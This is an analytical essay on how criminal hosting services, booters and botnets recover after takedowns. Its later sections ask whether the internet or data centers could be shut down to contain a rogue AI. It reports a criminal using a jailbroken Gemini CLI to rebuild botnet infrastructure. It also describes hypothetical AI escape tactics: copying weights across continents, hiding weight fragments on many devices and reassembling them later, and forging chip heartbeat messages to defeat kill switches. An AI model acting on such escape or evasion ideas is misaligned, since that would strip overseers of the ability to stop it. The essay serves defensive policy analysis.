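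In 2021 a court convicted eight people of forming a criminal organisation and sentenced the main defendant to five years and nine months in prison. It acquitted them of aiding their customers' crimes, because prosecutors could not prove that they had known about particular offences and helped with them. Prosecutors commonly face this difficulty, since a host can claim that it doesn't look at what its customers do.

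Ignored complaints can help prosecutors show that a hosting company knew about its customers' crimes. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that authorities in three countries, an American child protection centre and a victim's lawyer had complained to Virtualine about a customer who distributed child sexual abuse material. The company continued to serve that customer.

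In October 2026 the FBI obtained a court order and seized Virtualine's main domain name. This took down the firm's public website, but TRM Labs, a research firm that tracks cryptocurrency payments, warned that the operator might still be working and customers might still have their servers, as Kapko reports. The company could advertise under another name, and existing customers may already have had other ways to reach it.

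### How the methods compare

The table leaves out Virtualine, because it is too early to say what the loss of its domain name did.

| Target | Action | Known preparation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Two carriers refused traffic | About 4 months | Online for a few hours after 4 days; spam back to its old level in about 4 months |
| Troyak, 2010 | Carriers refused traffic | Not public | Within days |
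| Stark Industries, May 2025 | EU sanctions | Not public | No lasting interruption; new name after 9 days |
| Aeza, July 2025 | US sanctions | Not public | Addresses began moving after about 3 weeks |
| Media Land, November 2025 | US, British and Australian sanctions | Not public | No public measurement |
| MaxiDed, 2018 | Seizure, two arrests | More than 2 years | None known |
| CyberBunker, 2019 | Around 400 servers seized, arrests | Nearly 5 years | None known |
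| Zservers, February 2025 | Sanctions, 127 servers seized | More than 1 year | No clear record |
| CrazyRDP, November 2025 | About 250 servers seized | Not public | No clear record |
| WorkTitans, May 2026 | More than 800 servers seized, two arrests | Not public | No clear record |

Of the three methods, only seizure stops the machines. If a carrier refuses to serve the host, the servers keep running without a connection, and sanctions may leave them running and connected. After a seizure, the host has to buy or rent new servers before it can use its addresses again. If a used server cost $1,000, replacing 800 would cost $800,000, nearly three times MaxiDed's total profit before wages.

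Police also get evidence from seized servers. MaxiDed's records included payments, customer accounts and support messages, which could help investigators find the customers as well as the owners. Sanctions leave these records with the company. Arrests matter too, because owners have the business contacts and experience to start another host but can't easily do so from prison.

The table makes seizure look more effective than it probably is. Police can only raid firms whose machines are in a cooperative country, often the Netherlands in these cases, so the hosts best protected from seizure are missing from the table's seizure cases. When a host never reappears under its old name, its customers may also have moved to a competitor. Noroozian and colleagues doubt that closing MaxiDed hurt its merchants much, because they could offer the same servers on another marketplace. Many of MaxiDed's customers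 were used to losing a server and renting another.

Seizing servers doesn't take away a company's IP address blocks. Unless the registry or a court intervenes, the owners can announce the same blocks from other machines. After the CyberBunker raid, another company took over the bunker's old addresses and let researchers record the incoming traffic. Months later, infected computers were still trying to contact command servers that no longer existed. If the original owners had kept the addresses and put a new server behind them, they might have regained control of those computers.

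The three methods also differ in how long they take. Carriers can disconnect a host in an evening once they have the evidence, while police may need years. Disconnection is therefore the obvious choice for stopping an attack already under way, provided that the host has few carriers and they are willing to act. The McColo case suggests that police should be ready to seize the servers soon afterwards, before the host finds another connection.

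### What happened to innocent customers

A bulletproof host may have some legitimate customers, who might have chosen it for its price or not known what else it hosted. At MaxiDed, about 2,300 paying customers (34 percent) never bought a server that allowed abuse, though some of them abused ordinary servers. The proportion of legitimate customers must vary widely between hosts. Dutch police said that only criminals had used CrazyRDP.

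The raid on WorkTitans probably did more harm to legitimate users. THE.Hosting presented itself as a normal company, and anyone who had kept a website there without a backup lost it. Nesterenko said that closing a legitimate infrastructure company would harm many people who had done nothing wrong. He has an interest in saying so, but the raid probably did harm some innocent customers of THE.Hosting.

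In The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026), MIRhosting says that the action against WorkTitans didn't affect its other customers' services. MIRhosting had supplied WorkTitans only with space, power and a connection, so investigators could take that company's servers and leave the rest.

Cutting off a target is harder when it shares machines with other customers. In June 2011 the FBI seized servers from DigitalOne, an ordinary hosting company, at a data center in Virginia, and knocked unrelated customers offline. Network Computing's *Are You Ready For An FBI Server Takedown?* reports that DigitalOne had no backup site and could do little about the seizure if the court order was valid. Its chief executive said the company would probably start offering customers backups in a separate data center.

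Police could reduce this harm by copying the disks and returning legitimate customers' files, but checking hundreds of servers takes time, and some customers would be without their data for months. A carrier's refusal to connect the host is less destructive, because the files stay on the server and customers can retrieve them if the host reconnects. Criminals can also retrieve theirs, as the Rustock operators did during the few hours McColo was back online.

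## How quickly disrupted networks return

Emotet was gone for ten months after police took it over, while Aeza began moving to a new company about three weeks after the United States sanctioned it. Single cases like these don't show what usually happens, but a few studies have measured recovery across many targets. They suggest that overall crime typically recovers within about three months, and often much sooner.

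### Services that sell attacks

The best data are on booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month. Many customers are probably teenagers, some of whom use the attacks to disconnect opponents from online games.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied an international police campaign against booters in *Assessing the Aftermath*. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters, about half the number running at the time. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. On May 5, 2023, authorities seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, including nine they had already targeted in December. The researchers had been checking every known booter each week, and they also followed the booters' Telegram channels, where operators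 announce new addresses to customers.

Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May came back, with a median time of 42 hours.

The booters that returned had 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before, but the number of attacks worldwide recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues measured this with two networks of decoy machines that attackers try to exploit, alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the running totals that booters publish to impress customers. After the December seizures, weekly attacks fell from about 45,000 to 25,000 on one decoy network and from 80,000 to 40,000 on the other. Netscout's count of the kind of attack that booters usually sell fell from 100,000 to 70,000, and the booters' own count fell from 55 million to 45 million. The number of attacks varies widely between these sources,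 but the counts fell and recovered at roughly the same times. None showed a clear effect from the May seizures.

In an earlier study, *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used data from decoys to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, given long-term growth and the time of year. They then looked for periods when the actual number was well below the estimate and found five, each of which followed a widely reported event.

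| Event | Attacks below the expected level | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30 percent | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24 percent | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter at the time, April 2018 | 21 percent | 3 weeks |
| American court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40 percent | 8 weeks |
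| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32 percent | 10 weeks |

Finding the dips first and then looking for events to explain them makes it easier to find a match by chance. The differences between countries are some evidence against chance in the case of the Webstresser takedown. Attacks fell afterward in the United States and Germany but more than doubled in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. Collier and colleagues think the Dutch increase was retaliation. An increase in that country would be an unlikely coincidence if the takedown had no effect on attackers.

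The durations in the table are less certain than they look. Vu and colleagues say that attacks took about six weeks to recover from the 2018 operation, rather than the ten weeks reported in the earlier study, even though all four of that study's researchers also worked on the later one.

### Three malware operations

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) examined how malware spreads after a takedown. It used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software who had agreed to share them. The sample covered one day a week for a year from October 2015 and contained 81.5 million downloads. The records showed which servers were spreading three kinds of malware, all of which police had targeted in autumn 2015, directly or through a partner.

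Dridex, which stole bank logins, grew during a two-month sinkhole operation. The number of servers spreading it kept rising until around the start of March 2016, then fell for reasons the researchers could not determine. Dorkbot, a worm, briefly used far fewer servers after police seized some of its infrastructure in December, but people downloaded it about as often as before.

Upatre was a program that installed other malware, notably the bank-theft program Dyre. Upatre's activity fell for about five weeks after police in Moscow arrested Dyre's operators in November 2015. In April 2016 Upatre began to spread through a new set of domain names, including, on a single day, 139 that a formula had probably generated.

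The police action against Dridex may not have been the complete failure it appears to be. Ife and colleagues could see the servers that spread the malware but not necessarily the command servers, which may have been the sinkhole's target. An operator who is losing infected computers has good reason to infect more. The records also begin after the first police actions against Dridex, so they don't show how it behaved before the police intervened.

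Three botnets are too few to show what is typical, especially since police chose them as targets. But Ife and colleagues cite a broader 2015 study in which Edwards and colleagues modelled spam from individual internet providers. They found that most botnet takedowns had little effect after six weeks, and that the effects lasted longest when the takedown involved a seizure.

### Why recovery is hard to measure

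When activity falls in one place, it may have moved somewhere else. In the spring of 2019, attacks recorded by the decoy machines had levelled off after the FBI's December operation, but the booters' own totals were growing again. Anyone with only the decoy data would have thought the operation was still working. Collier and colleagues think booters had switched to botnets, which send traffic straight to the target without involving the decoys.

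Successors also change their names. Of the 25 booters that came back after December 2022, 19 used a domain name very similar to the old one, presumably so that customers would recognise it. An operator who started again under an unrelated name and in a new Telegram channel would probably look like one who had quit, so the share of booters that left the market may be lower than the 48 percent that disappeared.

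Some of the 23 booters that never returned would probably have closed soon anyway, if a year is a long time for a service that sells attacks. *From Mirai to Gorilla*, by Weyns, Ferrero and colleagues, describes a botnet that sold attacks from autumn 2024 to summer 2025 and calls that unusually long.

Police like to act just before Christmas, but attack counts often dip then anyway. Two of the four datasets showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit.

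Police announcements mostly count what police seized, which is a poor guide here, as it was for Operation Endgame. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both waves, so seizing half of all booters did not remove half the market. In March 2026 American authorities disrupted botnets of more than 3 million hijacked devices. In Security Boulevard's *DOJ Disrupts Botnets, But DDoS Threats Remain, Security Pros Warn* (2026), Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence, predicts that the botnets will return because the devices and the business model are still there.

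Academic studies are not fully independent of the police. Some of Vu's co-authors helped with the campaign they evaluated, and some of their visitor data came from the warning page that replaced the seized sites. But they concluded that the campaign had limited effects, so these ties probably didn't bias them much in its favour.

### Arrests

Arrests keep some operators from starting again, but they don't directly explain most of the closures in December 2022. Police arrested seven people, and 23 booters disappeared. Unless a few people ran most of those sites, most of the operators must have quit without being arrested. Some wrote on Telegram that the business had become too risky, so other people's arrests may have helped persuade them.

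A larger group can survive the loss of a member. Police arrested one of Dridex's operators in August 2015, and American authorities had served notices of indictment on four others, but Dridex still grew that autumn.

Even when an arrest ends one service, its competitors keep operating. In August 2025, American prosecutors charged an Oregon man with running Rapper Bot, a botnet used for attacks. In October, KrebsOnSecurity reported that another botnet, Aisuru, had set a record with an attack of nearly 30 trillion bits per second.

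Publicity about sentencings seems to have even less effect. Two of the five dips that Collier and colleagues found followed a sentencing, but several other sentencings in the same period had no measurable effect. Other events may also have contributed to the dip after the Mirai case. The researchers leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to work.

### Losing the only copy

In theory, a service that lost its only copy of its code or data would have to start from scratch. None of these studies documents such a case, probably because copies are easy to make and criminals share them.

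Mirai's source code appeared on HackForums on September 30, 2016, apparently because its author feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks later, a Mirai botnet attacked a company that many websites relied on, causing outages at Twitter and Netflix. Criminals were still building on Mirai almost a decade later. The source code of many booters has leaked too, and after the 2022 seizures at least one operator offered a booter's code for sale.

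The booters also returned despite losing data. Many operators erased their own logs after the seizures because they feared the police, and customers had to register again. Some operators extended customers' subscriptions to make up for the downtime.

This cause is therefore untested, not refuted. It could matter for something expensive to recreate that its owner has never copied, but booters are inexpensive to recreate and their owners have copies.

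### Customers' trust

Many customers never followed the booters to their new addresses, some probably out of fear. Britain's National Crime Agency had set up fake booters that warned people who tried to register, and revealed this in March 2023. Members of HackForums then warned each other about the traps. They also seemed more worried about arrest than five years earlier, when they had mostly mocked the police as incompetent.

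But some customers may not have found the new sites, so the drop in visits doesn't show how many were scared off. A popular directory of booters shut down after the December seizures, and booters disappeared from search results. Seventy-five percent of the internet addresses that visited the seized domains visited only one of them, so many customers may not have known of an alternative.

Making it harder for customers to find booters seems to work better than closing a single booter. The longest dip in the table came after HackForums, the main place to advertise and compare booters, closed its booter section following a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. The market took 13 weeks to recover.

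From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency also bought Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had grown throughout 2017 but stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the adverts ended. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds and had a longer effect than any takedown in these studies, although it held attacks steady rather than reducing them.

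The damage to the seized booters' reputations reduced demand only briefly. New booters set up, and attacks returned to their previous level in six weeks, even though the seized booters had lost most of their visitors.

### Repeated action

If a service needs r days to return and police take it down every T days, it is offline for about r/T of the time, as long as r is smaller than T. For example, a hypothetical service that needs 6 days to return and is taken down every 60 days is offline 10 percent of the time. If its operator cuts the return time to 3 days, this falls to 5 percent. To get back to 10 percent, police would have to take it down every 30 days, twice as often as before.

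The two waves against booters were 142 days apart, and the median booter in the second wave needed 42 hours, or 1.75 days, to return. At that pace the booter would be down for

1.75 / 142 ≈ 1.2 percent of the time.

To keep the network down half the time, police would have to seize it every three and a half days, which they could hardly do given how long it takes to collect evidence and obtain court orders.

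The formula assumes that the service always returns at full strength. In December 2022 nearly half of the booters never came back and the rest lost most of their visitors, so 1.2 percent greatly understates the damage to individual booters. But customers can go to a competitor while a booter is down, so the market as a whole may lose less than the formula predicts.

Repeated seizures seem to have had diminishing returns. If every booter in the second wave had had the same 52 percent chance of returning as those in the first, the chance that all 11 would return would have been

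0.52^11 ≈ 0.08 percent.

The first wave very likely removed the less committed operators. Those who remained were better prepared. The median time between registering a new domain name and having a working site fell from eight hours in the first wave to two in the second.

Repeated takedowns may still be useful. The study covers only two waves, and the second was less than a quarter the size of the first. Vu and colleagues think it might take more waves to break up the committed group that remains. Police seized another 27 booters in December 2024, but the study's attack data end in June 2023. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), the researchers write that it would be a win if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and served only more committed criminals.

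### Replacement hosting

Cheap replacements are the most obvious reason services return so fast. A booter's operator needs a new domain name and somewhere to host the site, and some operators kept spare names ready. Operators can also move to companies that are harder for police to reach. American companies had registered 88 percent of the domains seized in the first wave but only 69 percent in the second, though the second figure is based on just 13 domains.

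The malware operations could move to even more places. Within a year, Dorkbot's main server moved from Germany to Poland, France, the Netherlands and back to France. The moves began before the takedown, so they were probably routine. Dridex used servers in up to 35 countries at a time and spread through ordinary file-sharing services such as Dropbox, which police could not seize without harming millions of legitimate users.

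But some parts of the business are harder to replace than a website. Many small booters only sell attacks that a larger booter carries out. In the traffic to the seized domains, ten suppliers received 97 percent of the automated requests for attacks. When police closed Webstresser, several smaller booters disappeared too, probably because they had depended on it. Targeting suppliers could close many services at once, but attacks recovered three weeks after Webstresser closed, which suggests that new suppliers appear quickly.

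### Rebuilding with AI

AI tools can now do much of the technical work of setting up a new server. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, from the security company Trend Micro's research team, describes a criminal who controlled eight computers at a dental clinic. In March 2026, after security software began to block the connection to the old command server, the criminal asked Google's Gemini to move the operation to a new one. Gemini did the setup and fixed the errors with very little help.

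Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that the botnet's new server took six minutes to start running. When the operator came back from a break an hour and a half later, none of the infected computers had connected to it. It took 2 hours and 40 minutes in all for every computer to reconnect.

This was also easier than recovering from a seizure, because the operator chose when to move, still had the old server, and apparently still controlled the address that the infected computers contacted. An operator who has lost all three may have to infect new computers. The AI was less helpful with that. It refused the criminal's request for a self-spreading program, and the criminal gave up on the idea.

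TrendAI concludes that takedowns still work but matter less when criminals can rebuild so quickly. Trend Micro sells protection against such criminals, so it has some incentive to make the threat sound serious, but the timings come from the operator's own logs. TrendAI also estimates that an experienced developer could have written the code in a day, so the AI would probably save a beginner much more time than an expert.

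For booters, faster setup might not shorten r by much. In the second wave, the median booter took 42 hours to return, but only two hours to get a site running after registering a new domain name. If AI had cut those two hours to a few minutes, the booter would still have been down for about 40 hours. In the first wave, setup took eight of the 19 hours, so AI could have saved more. These comparisons are rough because medians don't subtract exactly.

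AI may have a bigger effect on how fast the market recovers. After the 2022 seizures, attacks returned to their old level partly because new booters opened. Running a booter used to require some technical skill or the money to hire someone who had it. If beginners can now run one with an AI tool, police may have less than six weeks before newcomers replace the closed services. Nobody seems to have measured this yet.

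## Could the whole internet be shut down?

Iran's 87-day shutdown and the largest botnet seizures left almost all of the world's internet running. An AI that had copied itself onto computers on every continent could survive a cut in any one country, so some people have suggested shutting down the whole internet. A November 2025 RAND paper by Vermeer examines how this might be done and concludes that a worldwide shutdown would be very hard to carry out and at best would contain the AI without removing it.

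Vermeer considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. Vermeer assumes an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and that threatens an imminent catastrophe. The purpose of a shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself further and its existing copies from working together.

| Method | Who would have to act | What else would have to be true |
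|---|---|---|
| Withdraw routes | Nearly all of the largest carriers, most of them probably outside the United States | The carriers can act quickly, and the AI can't set up fast routes through smaller networks |
| Stop the DNS root servers | All 12 operators | The AI needs domain names, and stored copies of the root's data don't keep names working |
| Disconnect exchange points and cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Nearly all countries agree, and traffic can't take other paths |

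### Withdrawing routes worldwide

Egypt's government was able to cut off the country through only a handful of providers. The closest equivalent for the whole world is the group of Tier 1 carriers, which can reach every other network without paying anyone to carry their traffic. No official list of these carriers exists, but Vermeer notes that one could guess the important ones by counting the networks that are their direct or indirect customers. Vermeer thinks nearly the entire internet would become unreachable if all the Tier 1 carriers withdrew their routes at once.

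*Shaping the Internet* (2018) seems to support this. It found that Tier 1 carriers announced only about 10 percent of the internet's addresses as their own, but could reach about 99 percent directly or through their customers. However, a carrier that can reach an address may not be the only route to it. Many networks also have direct links to each other, which would keep working if the carriers were shut down.

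*Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet* (Arnold, He and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much of the internet each network could reach without the Tier 1 carriers or the next tier down. The big cloud providers could still reach over 76 percent, more than almost any other network. Many smaller networks also had alternatives. *Unpacking a flattened Internet* (Arnold, 2020) counts 8,374 networks that could each reach at least 1,000 others without the large carriers. But 1,000 networks are only a small part of the internet, so some of the 8,374 would still be cut off from most of it.

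These figures make the method look worse than Vermeer suggests. Vermeer worries that a very capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks. An AI running in a large cloud provider's data centers wouldn't need to, because the provider's existing links would keep it connected to most of the internet. Many home and office users would probably lose access to much more of the internet than the AI would.

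The large American carrier CenturyLink failed almost completely on August 30, 2020. The outage lasted nearly five hours, according to Medina and Kesavan's *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis*. Cloudflare's *August 30th 2020* (2020) reports that worldwide traffic fell by 3.5 percent, nearly all of it because CenturyLink's own internet customers in the United States were offline. Multiplying this figure by the number of Tier 1 carriers would not show the effect of losing them all, because the other carriers were still working and could take over some of the traffic.

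The outage also showed that a carrier can do more damage by announcing routes it can't serve than by withdrawing them. Customers who disconnected from CenturyLink expected their traffic to move to a backup carrier. But CenturyLink kept announcing their routes, as the security training organisation SANS reported at the time, so the rest of the internet kept sending CenturyLink traffic that it couldn't deliver. Vermeer suggests that carriers could do this on purpose to prolong a shutdown.

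However, carriers that opposed a worldwide shutdown could defend themselves by disconnecting from the ones taking part. Speed Matters' *Outage at CenturyLink data center leads to drop in global Internet traffic* reports that CenturyLink had to ask all the other Tier 1 carriers to disconnect from it so that it could reset its equipment, but carriers resisting a shutdown would not have to wait for a request. Vermeer also expects monitoring systems to detect such a large change and automatically reverse or filter it.

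### Stopping the root servers

The DNS root servers are at the top of the naming system. When a provider's DNS server looks up example.org for the first time, it queries a root server to find out which servers handle .org. There are 13 root server addresses, run by 12 organisations. Many machines at different sites share each address, and a query normally goes to a nearby one. Make Tech Easier (2026) reports 2,003 of these sites as of August 11, 2026.

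Nine of the 12 root server operators are headquartered in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore thinks the root servers might be an easier target than the carriers.

But all 12 operators would have to comply. DNS is designed to cope when only some of its servers respond, so a single operator that refused could keep names working if its machines could handle the load. If the three foreign operators refused and the queries were spread evenly, each would receive about 4.3 times (13/3) as many as usual. The operators build in a lot of spare capacity because criminals often flood DNS servers with traffic.

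An attack on December 23, 2025 tested that capacity. Root Server Operators' *December 2025 DDoS against multiple DNS root servers* (2026) reports that someone flooded ten of the 13 addresses with traffic that reached a combined peak of more than one terabit per second. Two of the addresses became about 30 percent less available and another two about 15 percent, according to Root Server Operators' *IETF125 Virtual Public Agenda*. The operators know of no errors that users would have noticed.

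The attack lasted less than ten minutes, however, so it is weak evidence about a longer shutdown. Providers' DNS servers store the answers they get from the root, so even a complete failure might have gone unnoticed for that long. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. This fits the measurements in *Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues, 2017), which found that some of the root's records expire after 24 hours and others after 48.

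Providers could hold out for longer if they had saved a copy of the root zone, the list of top-level domains and the servers that handle them. The file that comes with most DNS software wouldn't be enough because, as IANA's *Root Name Servers* explains, it contains only the names and addresses of the root servers.

The bigger problem is that software doesn't need domain names. Sality's bots stored each other's numerical addresses, so they could pass on orders without DNS, and an AI able to spread around the world could surely do the same. People would have much more trouble getting online services to work, since hardly anyone knows the numerical address of their bank or hospital. Stopping the root servers would therefore harm the people responding to the AI more than the AI itself.

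### Revoking certificates

Vermeer's paper also draws on Rothenberger and colleagues for a method that would need fewer organisations. BGP was designed to trust the routes that networks announce, which is why Pakistan Telecom could take YouTube offline worldwide with a false route. To prevent this, engineers have developed certificates that show which network may announce a prefix. The certificates depend on five regional registries, including RIPE NCC. A newer system, BGPsec, also has every network along a route sign the announcement.

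If every network relied on these checks, whoever controlled a registry's secret key could revoke a carrier's certificate. Other networks would then reject the carrier's routes, and those of any network whose certificate depended on the carrier's. A government could in theory disconnect thousands of networks by pressuring five organisations.

DNS has a similar weakness. An extension called DNSSEC lets a computer check that an answer is genuine, and all the checks lead back to a single root key. Anyone who gained control of that key could make genuine answers look false. The key is kept in special hardware at several guarded sites. If all that hardware became inaccessible, five of seven designated people would have to meet to rebuild the backup key.

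Rothenberger and colleagues conclude that remote kill switches are feasible, but they assume that everyone uses both systems and can't go back to the old ones. In 2017, only about 6 percent of prefixes had a certificate of this kind, and DNS servers checked about 13 percent of queries. Vermeer cites an unrepresentative survey from 2022 in which only 15 percent of participants had reviewed or tested early versions of BGPsec.

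Even the root server operators have adopted routing certificates unevenly. Root Server Operators' *IETF126 Vienna Public Agenda* (2026) lists eight of the 13 root servers as having certificates for both their IPv4 and IPv6 addresses. None of the eight was using certificates to check routes received from other networks, although one was monitoring them.

The assumption that nobody could go back is also doubtful, because a provider could switch off the checks in an emergency. Rothenberger and colleagues reply that an attacker powerful enough to do all this could forge ordinary routes or DNS answers instead. That may be true of a hostile government attacking one country, the case they had in mind, but forging routes for the entire internet would be much harder to keep up. They estimate that recovery from a stolen key could take up to 48 hours, or longer if administrators had to install a new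 root key by hand. The effects of a revocation might therefore last a few days, or less where operators turned off the checks.

### Cutting the physical links

Physical cuts don't depend on any protocol, so an AI would find them harder to get around with software. But the world has over 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect them all in time to matter, even with generous assumptions about money and international cooperation.

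A partial cut might still cause widespread disruption. Undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99 percent of internet traffic between continents, and a few exchange points, in cities such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo, handle a disproportionate share of the rest. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic.

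That estimate seems optimistic. Vermeer cites a 2016 claim that 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. The claim is old, and it covers the data centers as a whole, so unplugging the exchange points inside them would stop only part of that traffic. Large internet companies also have private links to other networks, some own undersea cables, and satellites would remain.

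Slower connections would limit some of an AI's activities much more than others. Suppose that its model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a cable link that carries 10 billion bits per second, copying them takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Over a satellite link that carries 100 million bits per second, it takes

8 × 10^12 / 10^8 = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours.

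But an instruction of a few pages would still arrive in about a second. Although these speeds are invented, they suggest that cutting the cables would do far more to stop an AI from copying itself to another continent than to stop its existing copies from coordinating. It could still copy itself quickly within each continent. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, agrees that an incomplete shutdown could disrupt an AI but expects the AI to keep spreading globally.

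### Removing the AI without an internet

Even a perfect shutdown would leave every copy of the AI on its computer, and the copies could reconnect when the networks came back, as Egypt's bots apparently did in 2011. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that prepares for a shutdown by splitting its weights into pieces and hiding them on many people's phones and computers. A small program monitors the news and reassembles the pieces when it finds signs that governments are relaxing the shutdown. This is hypothetical, and the AI would first have to break into a very large number of devices, but governments still couldn't take silence as proof that the AI was gone. Gruetzemacher suggests that the surest solution would be to keep the networks off indefinitely or replace them, but doubts that anyone would do so unless the AI had already caused damage on a nearly existential scale.

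Meanwhile, the people hunting for the remaining copies would have to work without the internet. Vermeer notes that financial systems, traffic control, public safety and the military all depend on it to some extent. Rothenberger and colleagues add that engineers restoring a network need email, support forums and payment systems, which the same outage may have taken down. If routing and naming failed together, engineers might need each one working before they could restore the other.

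Vermeer also considers sending another AI to find and delete the rogue one, or to use up the computing power it needs. Both ideas are speculative, and Vermeer warns that an AI powerful enough to defeat the rogue one might be hard to control as well. Such a program would also have to spread through the networks that a shutdown would disable, so Vermeer suggests releasing it before cutting the internet. Gruetzemacher would rather contain the rogue AI first and remove it afterwards, but then someone would have to deliver the program separately to each disconnected network.

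The most extreme option in the paper is to destroy electronics by exploding nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions. Data centers might survive anyway, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse's strength tenfold. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer rightly finds this option very unattractive.

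### What if governments worked together?

Vermeer's pessimism applies to one country acting alone, with little notice, against an AI that has already spread. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating parts of a network or cutting the power to data centers, and calls them probably critical to any overall strategy. The paper is therefore poor evidence that nobody could stop an AI that still depends on a limited number of known buildings. Companies are already developing tools for more local shutdowns, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes.

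The assumption that the United States acts alone also makes the task much harder. Each government could cut off its own country, as many have done before. In Jim Cowie's 2012 ranking, 133 of about 223 countries and territories had fewer than ten providers with foreign connections, so a majority could probably disconnect quickly. The hardest cases would be well-connected countries such as the United States, which also has the most data centers. Cutting foreign connections would divide the internet into national networks. The AI could keep running inside each one, but each government would then have a smaller area to search and a domestic network to work with.

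This would take planning. Vermeer thinks that coordination before a crisis could make fast local and national responses possible, and Gruetzemacher proposes that countries negotiate in advance how they would separate their networks. Participants in RAND's exercise also wanted a detailed response plan ready beforehand, and thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once rogue agents had spread as widely as in the scenario. Vermeer helped write the report on that exercise, so it isn't fully independent support for Vermeer's paper.

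The exercise also suggests why governments might not act together in time. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI for the attack. A government that suspected a foreign rival would have little reason to take its own country offline at that rival's request, and the AI could keep spreading while officials tried to work out who was responsible.

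## Switching off AI systems in data centers

Governments would only need to shut down the whole internet if an AI had already spread around the world. The most capable models normally run in data centers that a few companies own or rent, and stopping one there should be much easier. Vermeer, quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, considers a worldwide cut almost impossible but calls a local one "probably technically trivial" because someone only has to unplug a cable. This assumes that someone knows which cable to unplug and the AI has no copies elsewhere.

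### Why a shutdown might be easy

A large model needs many specialised chips, and enough electricity and cooling to run them, which only certain buildings have. The owners of these buildings need permits and electricity contracts, so officials can find out whom to contact. Egypt's government cut off almost the whole country from the internet through a handful of licensed providers, and probably about as few companies run the most capable models.

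Most of these companies would also want to help. A large cloud provider would gain very little by sheltering a dangerous AI and could lose many ordinary customers, unlike a bulletproof host, which makes money by ignoring complaints. A data center also has staff who can switch off a particular machine, whereas the owners of computers in a botnet don't know their machines are infected.

Switching off the servers would also be more final than most internet shutdowns. Infected computers in Egypt kept running while the country was offline, but an AI stops running when its servers lose power. It would then need new hardware, and a server that can run a large model may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Many booters, by contrast, came back within a day or two because they needed little more than a new domain name and cheap hosting.

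Chipmakers could go further and make shutdown the default. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Hall's article that every data-center chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working if none arrived. An AI would have to forge these messages to keep the chips running, because there would be no shutdown command to block. But a fault in the system that sends the messages could stop every chip at once.

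### The order of June 12, 2026

A United States government order has already led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two leading AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, 2026. The letter cited national security and ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it announced the same evening that it was disabling both models for every customer.

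HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. On June 26 the government allowed a limited group of vetted users to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after the public had been without Fable 5 for 18 days.

According to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The formal order, a single letter to one company, then cut off two models worldwide within hours. This is good evidence for the hopeful view that governments can switch off AI systems.

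The order to Anthropic is weaker evidence about switching off an AI that is out of control, because neither model was trying to stay online and Anthropic could carry out the order with its ordinary access controls. The order also applied only to access, so Anthropic could keep the model weights and restore the service later.

American users lost access too, although the order did not mention them. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, reports that there was no warning or transition period. It argues that the order, which was meant to stop attackers from using the models, hurt people who were using them to defend computer networks.

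### Why a shutdown might fail

Unlike Egypt's internet routes, an AI model can be in several places at once. Its weights are a file that might take only about 13 minutes to copy over a fast link. If a copy is running in another building, switching off the original may achieve very little.

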